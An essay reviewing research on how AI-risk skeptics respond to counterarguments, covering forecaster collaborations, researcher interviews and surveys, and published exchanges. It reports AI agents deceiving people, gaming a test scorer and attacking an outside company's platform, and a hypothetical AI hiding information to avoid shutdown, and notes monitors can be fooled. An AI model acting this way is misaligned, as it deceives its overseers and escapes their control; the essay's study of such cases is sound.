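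Von Wendt, who admits a heavy bias toward Bengio and Tegmark, thought they had better arguments but did not answer some of the skeptics' simplest points, such as that people have always been afraid of new technology. A commenter added that when Mitchell said a superintelligent AI would obviously understand what people want, Bengio and Tegmark could have replied that it might understand and not care. If that is a fair account, part of the audience heard objections without answers, as in the first AI Impacts poll. Another commenter thought the skeptics had the best points but still moved toward Bengio because the skeptics had said nothing new. A single comment is weak evidence, but people would react this way if objections they already knew had already affected their views.

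### Eight weeks of argument

A skeptic might need longer than an evening's debate to absorb the other side's reasoning, and in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute gave people eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI.

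The project gave each side many opportunities to answer the other. The skeptics first read a series of essays on AI risk and later questioned specialists, at least one of them from Google DeepMind. Members of the two groups argued on an online forum and met in pairs for a video call every two weeks, during which each had to summarize the other's views. Moderators stepped in when a discussion became hostile. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31, and the institute paid them for most of that time. The table gives their estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilization by 2100.

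| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20, almost entirely because the worried group's median fell. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that sounds like it came from the discussions, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who was correcting a typo. Their average fell while their median rose, so the group did not move clearly in either direction.

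Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason. At the end, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists largely matched. Both wrote, for example, that the skeptics' case rests on the difficulty of killing everyone and the lack of real-world evidence for theories about AI. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed at least one gap: the skeptics had left out the worried group's leading argument, that avoiding extinction would also require many things to go right. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Still, the skeptics had heard far more rebuttals than any essay could contain, and understood most of them well enough to repeat.

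This is the most discouraging result for writers who hope to win over skeptics by answering their objections, but the way the institute chose the participants makes it less decisive. The skeptics had all taken part in a 2022 forecasting tournament that rewarded people for sharing persuasive arguments, and the institute picked those who had still put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. People who had already resisted months of argument were likely to resist two more months of it. An engineer who doubts the risk but has never looked into it could respond quite differently.

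Small changes in the skeptics' views are also hard to see on a scale of percentage points. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a one in ten chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, because their possible future estimates must average out to the present one. The skeptics' median rose by a fifth, from 0.10% to 0.12%. If that change is real, and with 11 people it may not be, it would be wrong to say that the arguments had no effect.

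The two groups disagreed less about where AI is heading than these numbers suggest. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at almost all economically important thinking. The skeptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. Much of the dispute was about speed. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Most of the skeptics already expected AI to become very capable, so there would have been little point in rebutting the claim that it never will.

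The skeptics distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, but they also said they expected to become more worried if testers found that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. As Kestin and Soares point out, AI systems reached that standard more than a decade ahead of forecasters' predictions. This is evidence about how fast AI improves, which the two groups disagreed about, but not about whether AI will resist control, so it is hard to guess what the skeptics would say today.

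Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because participants would see a change of mind among people whose reasoning they trust as a sign of important new evidence, though wanting to agree with those people could also play a part.

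## How machine learning researchers have responded to AI risk readings

Most of the skeptics in that project took part as forecasters, not as people who build AI systems. Machine learning researchers have discussed AI risk in long interviews and reacted to short readings about it in two surveys. None of these studies showed some researchers a one-sided message and others a two-sided version of it, so none tests the effect of adding objections. But they do show which objections technical readers hold and which texts they like, and some of those texts happened to include objections.

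### Ninety-seven conversations

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences. Gates later said the invitation had not mentioned AI safety, which should have kept people who were already worried from being overrepresented. But few of those invited replied, and Gates thought this biased the sample toward friendly people.

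Gates presented the researchers with two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. In one interview, Gates illustrated the second argument with an AI that runs a company and notices that its plans fail whenever people shut it down. The AI needs their approval and they want a one-page memo, so it sends one that leaves out some information.

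The researchers were split on both arguments. During the conversations, 55 said the argument about shutdown was valid and 51 said it was not; 15 of them said both. Those who rejected it mostly thought that designers would not give a system an objective that led to such behavior, or that people or other AI systems would be watching. Researchers who objected to the first argument said that engineers would solve such problems in the normal course of development, that tests would catch them before release, or that people have badly aligned goals too and the world copes. Seventeen considered misuse of AI a bigger problem, and 11 considered other large-scale risks more dangerous.

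About one in five interviewees thought that humanity would never build such AI, usually because they couldn't see how current progress would lead to it. The interviews took place months before the release of ChatGPT, so that objection is probably much rarer now. The objection about designers' choices doesn't depend on how capable AI is, and it is harder to answer than "we can always turn it off". A researcher may accept that a system with the wrong goal would resist a shutdown, but doubt that competent people would give it such a goal.

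Gates also replied to objections, so the interviews resembled a refutational message tailored to each person. Asked whether they had changed their minds about anything, 24 of the 58 researchers who answered said yes (41%). That share is too high for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds. If none of the other 39 researchers had changed their minds, the figure would be about 25%.

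Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Forty-two said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new in their work. Gates did not ask what the effect on their beliefs was. Researchers who had not accepted the first argument reported a lasting effect more often (about 60%) than those who had (45%), so some may have remembered an interesting conversation without coming closer to Gates's view. None of those who had told Gates they might be interested in alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) reported doing anything new in their work.

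These are the most encouraging figures on technical readers, but Gates had no comparison group, such as researchers who heard the same arguments without any replies to their objections. The replies might explain the changes of mind, but so might an hour or so of attention from a polite interviewer. Marius Hobbhahn, who talked to more than 100 academics about AI safety, formed similar impressions. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that Hobbhahn recommended explaining instead of trying to convince, and not dismissing criticism. Hobbhahn based this advice on experience and didn't test it against another approach.

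The AI Risk Discussions website has 83 of the interview transcripts and an interactive walkthrough by Lukas Trötzmüller, which presents the interviewees' most common views along with counterarguments. The walkthrough is a refutational message for a technical audience, built from that audience's own objections. Apparently nobody has measured whether it changes readers' minds.

### How common each objection is

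Severin Field used the interviews to build a survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field used the language model Claude to extract objections and counterarguments from 42 of the transcripts, then turned the nine most common into statements for people to agree or disagree with. Some statements express a skeptic's view and others a worried person's. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. The survey defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

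The table shows the share who agreed with each statement before reading anything, and the average answer in each profession on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agreed | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
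| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 2.40 | 2.29 | 3.57 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
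| Some AIs may have welfare that we should care about | 57% | 3.29 | 3.21 | 4.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

None of the objections had majority support. Since 43% called the risks overstated and 77% said researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both. These people dispute how large the risk is, so an essay that treats them as denying it altogether would not address their objection.

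The professional groups were small. The shares that Field reports for each profession are consistent with a total of 86 people, and the averages in the last two columns are consistent with 14 people in industry and seven safety researchers. The difference between industry and academia on tools without goals (3.50 against 3.09) could easily be due to chance. People with strong views on AI risk, either way, may also have been more likely to answer the email, so the percentages are only a rough guide to researchers in general.

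These results may also be out of date, especially the finding that 42% thought AGI was too distant to worry about. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more skeptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. The two samples are too different to show a trend, and the interviews did not test a message. But researchers who see the automation of AI research as an urgent risk are unlikely to think AGI is too distant to worry about.

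### Unfamiliar terms

Field also asked participants how well they knew some ideas from AI safety. Of all participants, 33% had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and 63% for instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The usual answer to "we can always turn it off" relies on instrumental convergence.

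Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of participants had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well, and many others knew the name or a little more. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. More than half of the participants expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation, so at least 14% of them expected this and were unfamiliar with the term. Many participants were also unfamiliar with terms from within machine learning, with 41% reporting little or no familiarity with Markov random fields, a standard statistical model.

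People who knew the safety terms were less skeptical. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. If so, a writer should explain the ideas before rebutting objections.

The evidence for this is thin. Only about 20 to 25 people were familiar with scalable oversight, and they probably included all seven safety researchers, whose average of 1.29 on the off-switch statement means none of them agreed with it. Without them, the 15% would be a little over 20%, and it would represent only three or four people. It is also unclear whether reading about AI safety makes people more worried, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. The same problem affects a 2022 survey by AI Impacts,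 in which researchers who had thought more about advanced AI were more worried about it, according to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*.

### Four readings

After rating the nine statements, each participant read a short passage, which Field expected to take less than five minutes, and then rated the statements again. Field assigned the passages at random:

- an excerpt from *Of Myths and Moonshine*, in which Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, explains why AI might pursue the wrong goals
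- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* by Bill Joy, a well-known warning that is mostly about other technologies
- *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a vivid account of how AI might develop in the near future
- a *WIRED* article by Will Knight about preventing the malicious use of AI, which did not mention AGI or existential risk and served as a baseline

On average, people became slightly less likely to call the risks overstated and slightly more likely to say that researchers should be concerned, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance. The *WIRED* article had much the same effect as the other readings, which suggests that some of the change came from answering the same questions twice.

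Field asked participants how far they agreed that the arguments and evidence in the reading were "plausible and convincing", and Russell's excerpt was rated highest. But it did not detectably persuade them more than the other three passages did, at least on these nine statements.

### Whether Russell answers the skeptics

Russell wrote the text in 2014 as a reply in an online discussion that began with *The Myth Of AI*, an Edge talk in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that fears of AI resemble religious beliefs. The reply is only a few paragraphs long, and parts of it are two-sided.

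Russell begins with an objection from 1933, when the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell uses the story to answer the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had suggested that breakthroughs in AI may take centuries. This directly rebuts one of the most common doubts in Field's survey, that AGI is too far away. Russell then concedes that the story doesn't prove that AI will be the end of the world, and that many arguments for AI risk are unconvincing, especially those that rely on Moore's law (the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip) or on machines that spontaneously become conscious and evil.

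Russell then gives his main argument, which FHI, an Oxford research institute that studied existential risk, reproduced on its website. The real concern, he writes, is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". If a system optimizes a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and the result may be very bad if people care about one of those. For example, a system told only to maximize a factory's output has no reason to limit the factory's pollution. Russell adds that any sufficiently capable system will try to preserve itself so that it can complete its task.

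That last step answers the objection about the off switch, although Russell never states the objection. The argument also partly answers people who expect AIs to be tools without goals of their own, since the danger comes from a goal that the designers specified. But Russell leaves out Lanier's most distinctive point. Lanier imagined cheap drones that fly around killing people, and argued that they are equally dangerous whether terrorists or an algorithm controls them. In his view, fear of AI distracts people from the political problem of controlling the drones. Russell mentions that an AI could act through the internet and the world's infrastructure, but doesn't discuss whether we should worry about the infrastructure first.

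Russell's text is therefore a mostly one-sided argument with one clear rebuttal and some concessions near the beginning. Field used only an excerpt and does not say which one. If it was the passage FHI chose, participants never saw the rebuttal of Rutherford and Brooks, or the admission that many arguments for AI risk are bad.

One survey comment hints that the admission could have helped. Asked what was most implausible about their reading, a participant criticized an argument that extrapolated improvements over a number of years, and compared it to using Moore's law to predict human-level intelligence. The comment was evidently about Aschenbrenner. Russell had already dismissed such arguments, so this participant would have agreed with him. But Russell also didn't make the argument, and that alone might have prevented the complaint.

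The high rating can't be attributed to two-sidedness, because the passages differed in too many other ways. Russell is a famous AI researcher, and Knight is a journalist. Joy's essay is mainly about other technologies. Aschenbrenner tells a dramatic story, while Russell describes the danger as a problem in optimization, which machine learning researchers work on routinely.

### The texts researchers liked in 2022

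Russell's text did less well in an earlier study. In 2022 Gates and Collin Burns gave eight introductions to AI safety, all in the same order, to about 28 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. The researchers rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. They preferred three of the texts to Russell's, which came out about the same as one other.

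The researchers' favorite reading was a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, on how AI systems change qualitatively as they grow. According to Field, Steinhardt contrasts an "engineering" approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, with a "philosophy" approach, which uses thought experiments about far more advanced ones. A skeptical engineer would find their thinking described fairly. But Steinhardt wrote very little about existential risk in the posts, so readers had less to object to.

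The next two readings, a talk by Gates about the interviews and an essay by Sam Bowman, a language researcher at New York University, both deal with opposing views. The talk covered what researchers like those in the survey had said, so participants would have heard some of their own objections in it. Bowman responds to the suspicion that concern about AI is really a cover for effective altruism or some stranger movement. He answers "A little, but not really" about effective altruism, then describes how he came across the ideas. He also admits that models at the time lacked the awareness of their own situation that the worst scenarios require, and argues that this makes the problem harder to study in advance.

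The most openly two-sided text was John Schulman's *Frequent arguments about alignment* (2021), a dialogue between a Skeptic and an Advocate. Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, based it on conversations with machine learning researchers who did not specialize in safety. The Skeptic argues, for example, that alignment should get easier as models get smarter, because they will learn to distinguish a smile from real wellbeing. The Advocate replies that a model capable of giving the correct answer may still repeat the mistakes in the text it learned to imitate, and that smarter models will also be better at gaming their training. Schulman writes that the Skeptic "makes some decent points".

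This dialogue between a Skeptic and an Advocate is as close as any of the eight readings to the proposal to answer skeptics openly, and technical readers had good reason to respect its author. It ranked in the middle, about level with Russell's. The format may have been less fair than it looked. One forum reader pointed out that the Skeptic always spoke first and got one paragraph at a time, while the Advocate got three to six times as much. The other machine learning researchers who found it useful were mostly people who already wanted to argue the Advocate's side.

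The two least popular texts, by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, were also among the most direct about existential risk. The researchers commented that they wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and that they disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear. These preferences fit the ranking better than two-sidedness does. The ranking is also hard to use because researchers may have preferred the texts whose conclusions they found easiest to accept. Gates and Burns asked how much people agreed with each text but not how much it had changed their minds, so readers who loved Steinhardt's posts may not have changed their opinion of AI risk.

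Every participant read all the texts, so an early text could also have affected the ratings of later ones. Gates's own talk was in the set. Participants knew who was running the survey and had not yet been paid, though Gates thought they seemed quite willing to criticize. Russell's text ranked first of four in Field's survey and around the middle of eight in this one, which mostly shows that a text's rating depends on what else is on the list.

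### Settled views or too few people

Field describes two worldviews among participants. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that we can turn it off and that the risks are overstated. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives of its own, and thought that researchers should worry. Field suggests that people defend these worldviews, which would explain why quite different readings all produced only small shifts. Eight of the ten self-described experts at the Harvard event studied by Kestin and Soares also kept their initial estimates. If Field is right, choosing a better message will not help much with technical readers.

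But correlations between beliefs don't show that the beliefs are hard to change. The correlations are equally consistent with beliefs that could change together. If an engineer thinks the risks are overstated partly because we can turn AIs off, a good answer about the off switch might change both opinions.

The other explanation is that the survey was too small to detect a realistic effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. O'Keefe's averages suggest that a refutational message persuades about eight more people in every hundred than a one-sided message, which would be fewer than two people in a group of 22. The five-point scale could also miss real changes. Someone whose estimate of the chance of catastrophe doubled from 2% to 4% might well not change their answer to any of the nine statements.

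Field's survey found no clear difference between the passages, probably because it had too few participants to reliably detect a modest one. The survey does make it unlikely that reading any of these texts for five minutes produces a large change. It provides little evidence about texts written to answer the reader's own objections, because none of the four was. Participants rated "We can always just turn off our AIs" and eight other statements just before reading, so the objections were fresh in their minds, but Joy's essay and the *WIRED* article contained almost nothing about any of them.

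## Choosing and answering the objections of technical readers

A writer answering technical readers' objections has to choose which ones to address, word them fairly and reply to them, and these readers may know the subject better than the writer does. No experiment seems to have compared ways of doing this with machine learning researchers as the audience. The best guides are experiments on other audiences and cases in which well-known researchers answered skeptics in public.

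### What an expert will look for

Experts want to see an objection that real skeptics would recognize. Xu and Petty found that including weak opposing arguments did not help a message, and experts are well equipped to notice weak ones. Stuart Russell took this risk in an article for engineers, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). Early on, Russell lists arguments that "hardly merit refutation", such as that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. Russell had read or heard dozens of these, but doesn't say who made the ones on the list. An engineer with a more serious doubt mainly learns from the list that Russell thinks poorly of people who disagree. Quoting a skeptic's published words is safer, as is asking someone who holds the objection whether the paragraph states it accurately.

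Experts will also notice if the objection they care about is missing, as the soldiers in 1945 noticed that nobody had mentioned Russia. An essay can't include every objection, and the ones that matter most are common among its readers and would defeat the conclusion if they were right. "We can always turn it off" meets both conditions. The complaint that warnings about AI ignore its benefits may be common too, but it would not defeat the conclusion, because a technology can be both useful and dangerous.

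A rebuttal needs evidence as well as reasoning, and experts will ask where the evidence came from. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, did not put much weight on synthetic demonstrations of misalignment when it assessed AI agents in June 2026. A skeptical engineer will probably discount them too, arguing that researchers can design a scenario to produce almost any behavior. Behavior that nobody was trying to provoke is more convincing. If the only evidence comes from a staged scenario, the writer should say so before the reader finds out.

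Some objections have no good answer yet. In Hass and Linder's study, inadequate refutations seemed to strengthen students' resistance, so with readers who can recognize a weak answer, it is probably better to admit that an objection is still open. Yoshua Bengio does this in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). He grants that nobody has a quantitative model of future AI comparable to those of future climate, but argues that the possible harm is large enough to justify action anyway.

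### The objection that AI systems are tools

Many of the researchers in Field's survey expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own. Yann LeCun has defended a short version of this objection. Russell quotes him as seeing "no reason for AIs to have self-preservation instincts" unless people build them in.

Katja Grace's stronger version of the objection starts from utility maximization, which means always doing whatever best serves a particular goal. A utility maximizer has a reason to control anything that could help it, so a great many goals would make it dangerous. But real systems only approximate this, and some come much closer than others. A thermostat is nowhere near it, even a cleverer one that also works the windows. A system much closer to it might keep a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. Grace argues that systems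 could be very useful while staying well short of that. Customers might even prefer them, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

Grace also described what people would see if this objection were right. AI systems would plan strategically as they directed traffic, traded shares or tried to make Walmart profitable, but they would "rarely do anything shocking". A writer can compare this description with what has happened since 2022, which makes the objection more useful to discuss than a general remark about tools.

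### A weak answer and a stronger one

A weak rebuttal might run:

> Some people say that AI systems are only tools. But any sufficiently intelligent system will try to survive and gain power, whatever we build it to do.

This only asserts what the skeptic denies. Russell's article at least gives the usual reason, that a machine can't achieve its objective once it is off. But that reason applies only to a machine that pursues its objective as consistently as a utility maximizer would. Grace doubts that machines will be that consistent, and Russell gives no example of one that is. Bengio's simplest answer is that a small minority of people might deliberately give an AI the goal of preserving itself, because they value intelligence more than humanity. That could happen even if every AI were a tool. But a reader could accept this answer and conclude that the danger lies with those people, and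 many of the researchers Gates interviewed already worried most about misuse.

Events in 2026 make a stronger rebuttal possible:

> Many researchers expect AI systems to remain tools. Yann LeCun has argued that they will not try to protect themselves unless we build them to, and a system can be useful without pursuing any goal single-mindedly. But companies now sell agents that work toward a goal for hours, and when the work is hard, agents routinely deceive people or exceed their instructions to finish it. In July 2026, agents taking a security test at OpenAI spent days trying to trick the scoring system, and they attacked another company's platform, which nobody had told them to do. This does not show that AI systems seek power. In June, the evaluator METR knew of no agent that had taken such drastic steps to gain lasting power, except in artificial scenarios. But a system with no goals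 of its own can still do serious harm while pursuing a goal we gave it.

The statements about hard tasks and lasting power come from METR. The account of July comes from an investigation by METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research, summarized in Greenblatt's (2026) *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Greenblatt, the agents were trying to get the scorer to accept their cheating, so the attack does not contradict METR's June statement.

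This version names a skeptic and accepts part of what he says. Its main evidence is an incident that OpenAI did not stage to make a point about AI risk. It also drops the claim that AI systems seek power for its own sake, which the weak rebuttal depended on and the evidence does not support.

### The skeptic's reply

Skeptics are likely to blame the engineers for the July attack, as LeCun already has. They could add that it was a hacking test, and that the agents were tools for breaking into computers and broke into the wrong ones. On this view, the incident shows a need for better containment, which is an ordinary engineering problem.

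The skeptic also has evidence from 2026. METR found that the most advanced models relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks, so people can probably monitor them by reading it. Monitoring systems in real use had caught many instances of harmful behavior. This supports some of the researchers Gates interviewed in 2022, who had predicted that people would be watching. But METR also found that the monitoring systems varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled.

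Grace's account has proved only partly accurate. The agents schemed to pass a test and showed no sign of wanting more than that, much as Grace described. But they also attacked an outside company during the test, which is hard to reconcile with Grace's picture of systems that rarely do anything shocking. Companies now compete to sell agents, although Grace had suggested that people might mostly want systems that turn one thing into another, such as a description into a picture.

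After this exchange, the two sides could agree that AI agents pursue the goals people give them and sometimes do so in unacceptable ways. They would still disagree about what happens when the goals take years to achieve. An agent that runs a company has much more use for money and lasting access to other computers than one that has to pass a test. They would also disagree about whether ordinary engineering will fix the problem before it matters. An engineer who stops arguing that AI systems are tools and argues instead that we can supervise them has changed their mind about something important, but may still think that extinction is very unlikely.

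A writer can end the passage by saying what evidence would help settle the disagreement. The skeptic's position would be harder to defend if agents began keeping access or copies of themselves after finishing the task that required them, and the worried position would be harder to defend if agents took on much longer tasks for several years and never did this. The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project named similar evidence, so at least some skeptics would accept this test.

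### Objections go out of date

In August 2015, Luke Muehlhauser published a list of *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*. He wrote nine of the replies himself and labeled six of them as being about timelines, meaning how soon advanced AI would arrive. A year later the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked leading AI researchers when they expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said it would take more than 25 years, and 25% said it would never happen.

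That doubt was still common among the researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 and those Field surveyed later. Only about a quarter of Field's participants thought that existing methods could produce AGI. Bengio wrote in July 2024 that before ChatGPT, most AI researchers, himself included, had thought such abilities were decades away.

By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and it does a growing share of the research at the companies that build it. These systems largely extend the methods researchers were using when they answered Field's survey. The researchers who told Etzioni in an older survey that superintelligence would not arrive within 10 years were right, since no system yet surpasses people at nearly everything. But it is much harder than it was in 2022 to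 argue that superintelligence is "too far away to worry about" or that current methods have nearly reached their limit.

Skeptics have changed their arguments accordingly. In Seoul, for example, LeCun argued that progress comes gradually. Someone can believe this and still expect AI to surpass people within ten years. An essay showing that powerful AI is possible, or may come soon, does not answer this reader's objection. The writer would need to discuss how quickly AI could speed up AI research, and whether people would notice and correct mistakes in time.

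Concessions also go out of date. In 2024 Bengio agreed that dialogue systems did not reason and plan as well as humans, and thought it might take a breakthrough to combine the language skills of GPT-4 with the planning of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. This was fair to skeptics at the time, but a writer who repeated it today would concede more than the evidence requires, and a technical reader would wonder whether the writer had kept up with the field.

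Some rebuttals last longer because they don't depend on a forecast. Russell argues that if people learned an asteroid would hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He grants that the danger is decades away but argues that preparation could take just as long. The argument was sound when most researchers expected a long wait for advanced AI, and it would be sound again if progress stalled. It is less relevant to an engineer who expects advanced AI very soon but thinks it will do little harm.

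### How Russell and Bengio answered skeptics

In 2016 Etzioni used his survey to argue in *MIT Technology Review* that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell (2016) replied there with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, which answered the objections that experts think superintelligence is a long way off and that gloomy predictions ignore AI's benefits. Their reply to the first objection is effective because readers can check it. Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni counted this as evidence that he was unworried. An earlier survey by the philosopher Nick Bostrom had asked about danger, and more than half of those who responded saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity.

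Dafoe and Russell were less careful about tone. They accused Etzioni of making an ad hominem attack on Bostrom and of setting a trap with the survey, and they called the argument about benefits nonsense. Etzioni replied politely in print, apologizing for having quoted an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. Etzioni also agreed that scientists should judge AI risk by data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. But the response did not address the complaint that the survey never asked about danger. Etzioni wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining disagreements.

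Russell's 2019 article answers far more objections and names most of the people who made them. Andrew Ng had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replies that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. The psychologist Steven Pinker had argued that advanced societies have a culture of safety that will deal with the risks. Russell answers that such a culture consists of people pointing out what could go wrong, which is what the worried researchers are doing. The magazine editor Kevin Kelly had claimed that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell responds that, by the same reasoning, humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, and that this would not protect chimpanzees from humans.

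These answers are clear and mostly fair to the words they quote, but the explanation of why skeptics hold such views is not fair. Russell describes much of the skepticism as "denial" and suspects that the main motive for calling superhuman AI impossible is tribalism, an urge to defend the field against attack. An engineer who agrees with Ng will find a good argument in the article, but also the suggestion that they have been fooling themselves, which seems unlikely to help persuade them.

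Bengio's essay addresses 13 groups of readers, sorted by what they believe, under headings such as "For those who think that AGI and ASI will be kind to us" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). It concedes more than Russell's does. Bengio accepts that treaties are difficult and that publishing the code of today's AI systems may do more good than harm. But roughly half of the groups disagree about what to do, for example about regulation or competition with China, and those parts are no use to an engineer who doubts the danger. Bengio also doesn't say who made most of the arguments, so readers can't check whether the summaries are fair. The objection that AI systems are tools without goals has no heading of its own. The essay briefly discusses why an AI would want to preserve itself in its answers to people who expect AI to be kind.

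Russell and Bengio both put the burden of proof on the skeptics. Russell complains that they have not explained why superintelligent AI will necessarily remain under control, and Bengio wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes there is nothing to worry about. Skeptics can reply that nobody could supply such evidence about machines that don't exist, and that whoever predicts a catastrophe should prove it. Bengio does give a reason for his demand, which is that even a small probability deserves attention when the stakes are this high. A reader who puts the probability at one in 10 million, as Ng once did, may accept that principle and still do nothing.

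None of these texts appears to have persuaded the skeptics it answered. Bengio mentions many debates with his friend LeCun, who remains unworried. But public figures' reactions are poor evidence of how the engineers who read the exchanges react.

### Answering the reader's own objection

A writer has to guess what readers will object to, while someone in a conversation can ask. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that rebuttals of conspiracy theories often failed because people believe the same theory on different evidence, which a standard rebuttal may not address. They asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory in a three-round conversation that took about eight minutes, replying to the evidence each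 person had given. A control group talked with the model about something unrelated.

On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study and 12.3 points more in the second. Everyone started on the believing side of the scale, and in the first study 27% of those who discussed their theory ended on the doubting side, compared with 2% of the controls. The effect was just as strong two months later. It was smaller, at about 6 points, among people who said the theory was extremely important to how they saw the world.

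In 2026 the journal *Science* attached a warning to the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The correction that Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted that September still shows a drop in belief of about 20% among 2,044 people with complete data. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The main finding looks sound, though the exact figures above come from the original analysis.

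The experiments show that answering people's own reasons works, but not that it works better than answering the usual ones, because no group read a standard rebuttal. *Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 people, examined what produces the effect by varying the conversations in eight ways, such as telling people that the AI aimed to change their minds or making its answers concise. The effect disappeared only when the AI tried to persuade people without giving any counterevidence. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, the conversations also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human. Evidence seems to matter more than who presents it, so the approach may also work for human writers.

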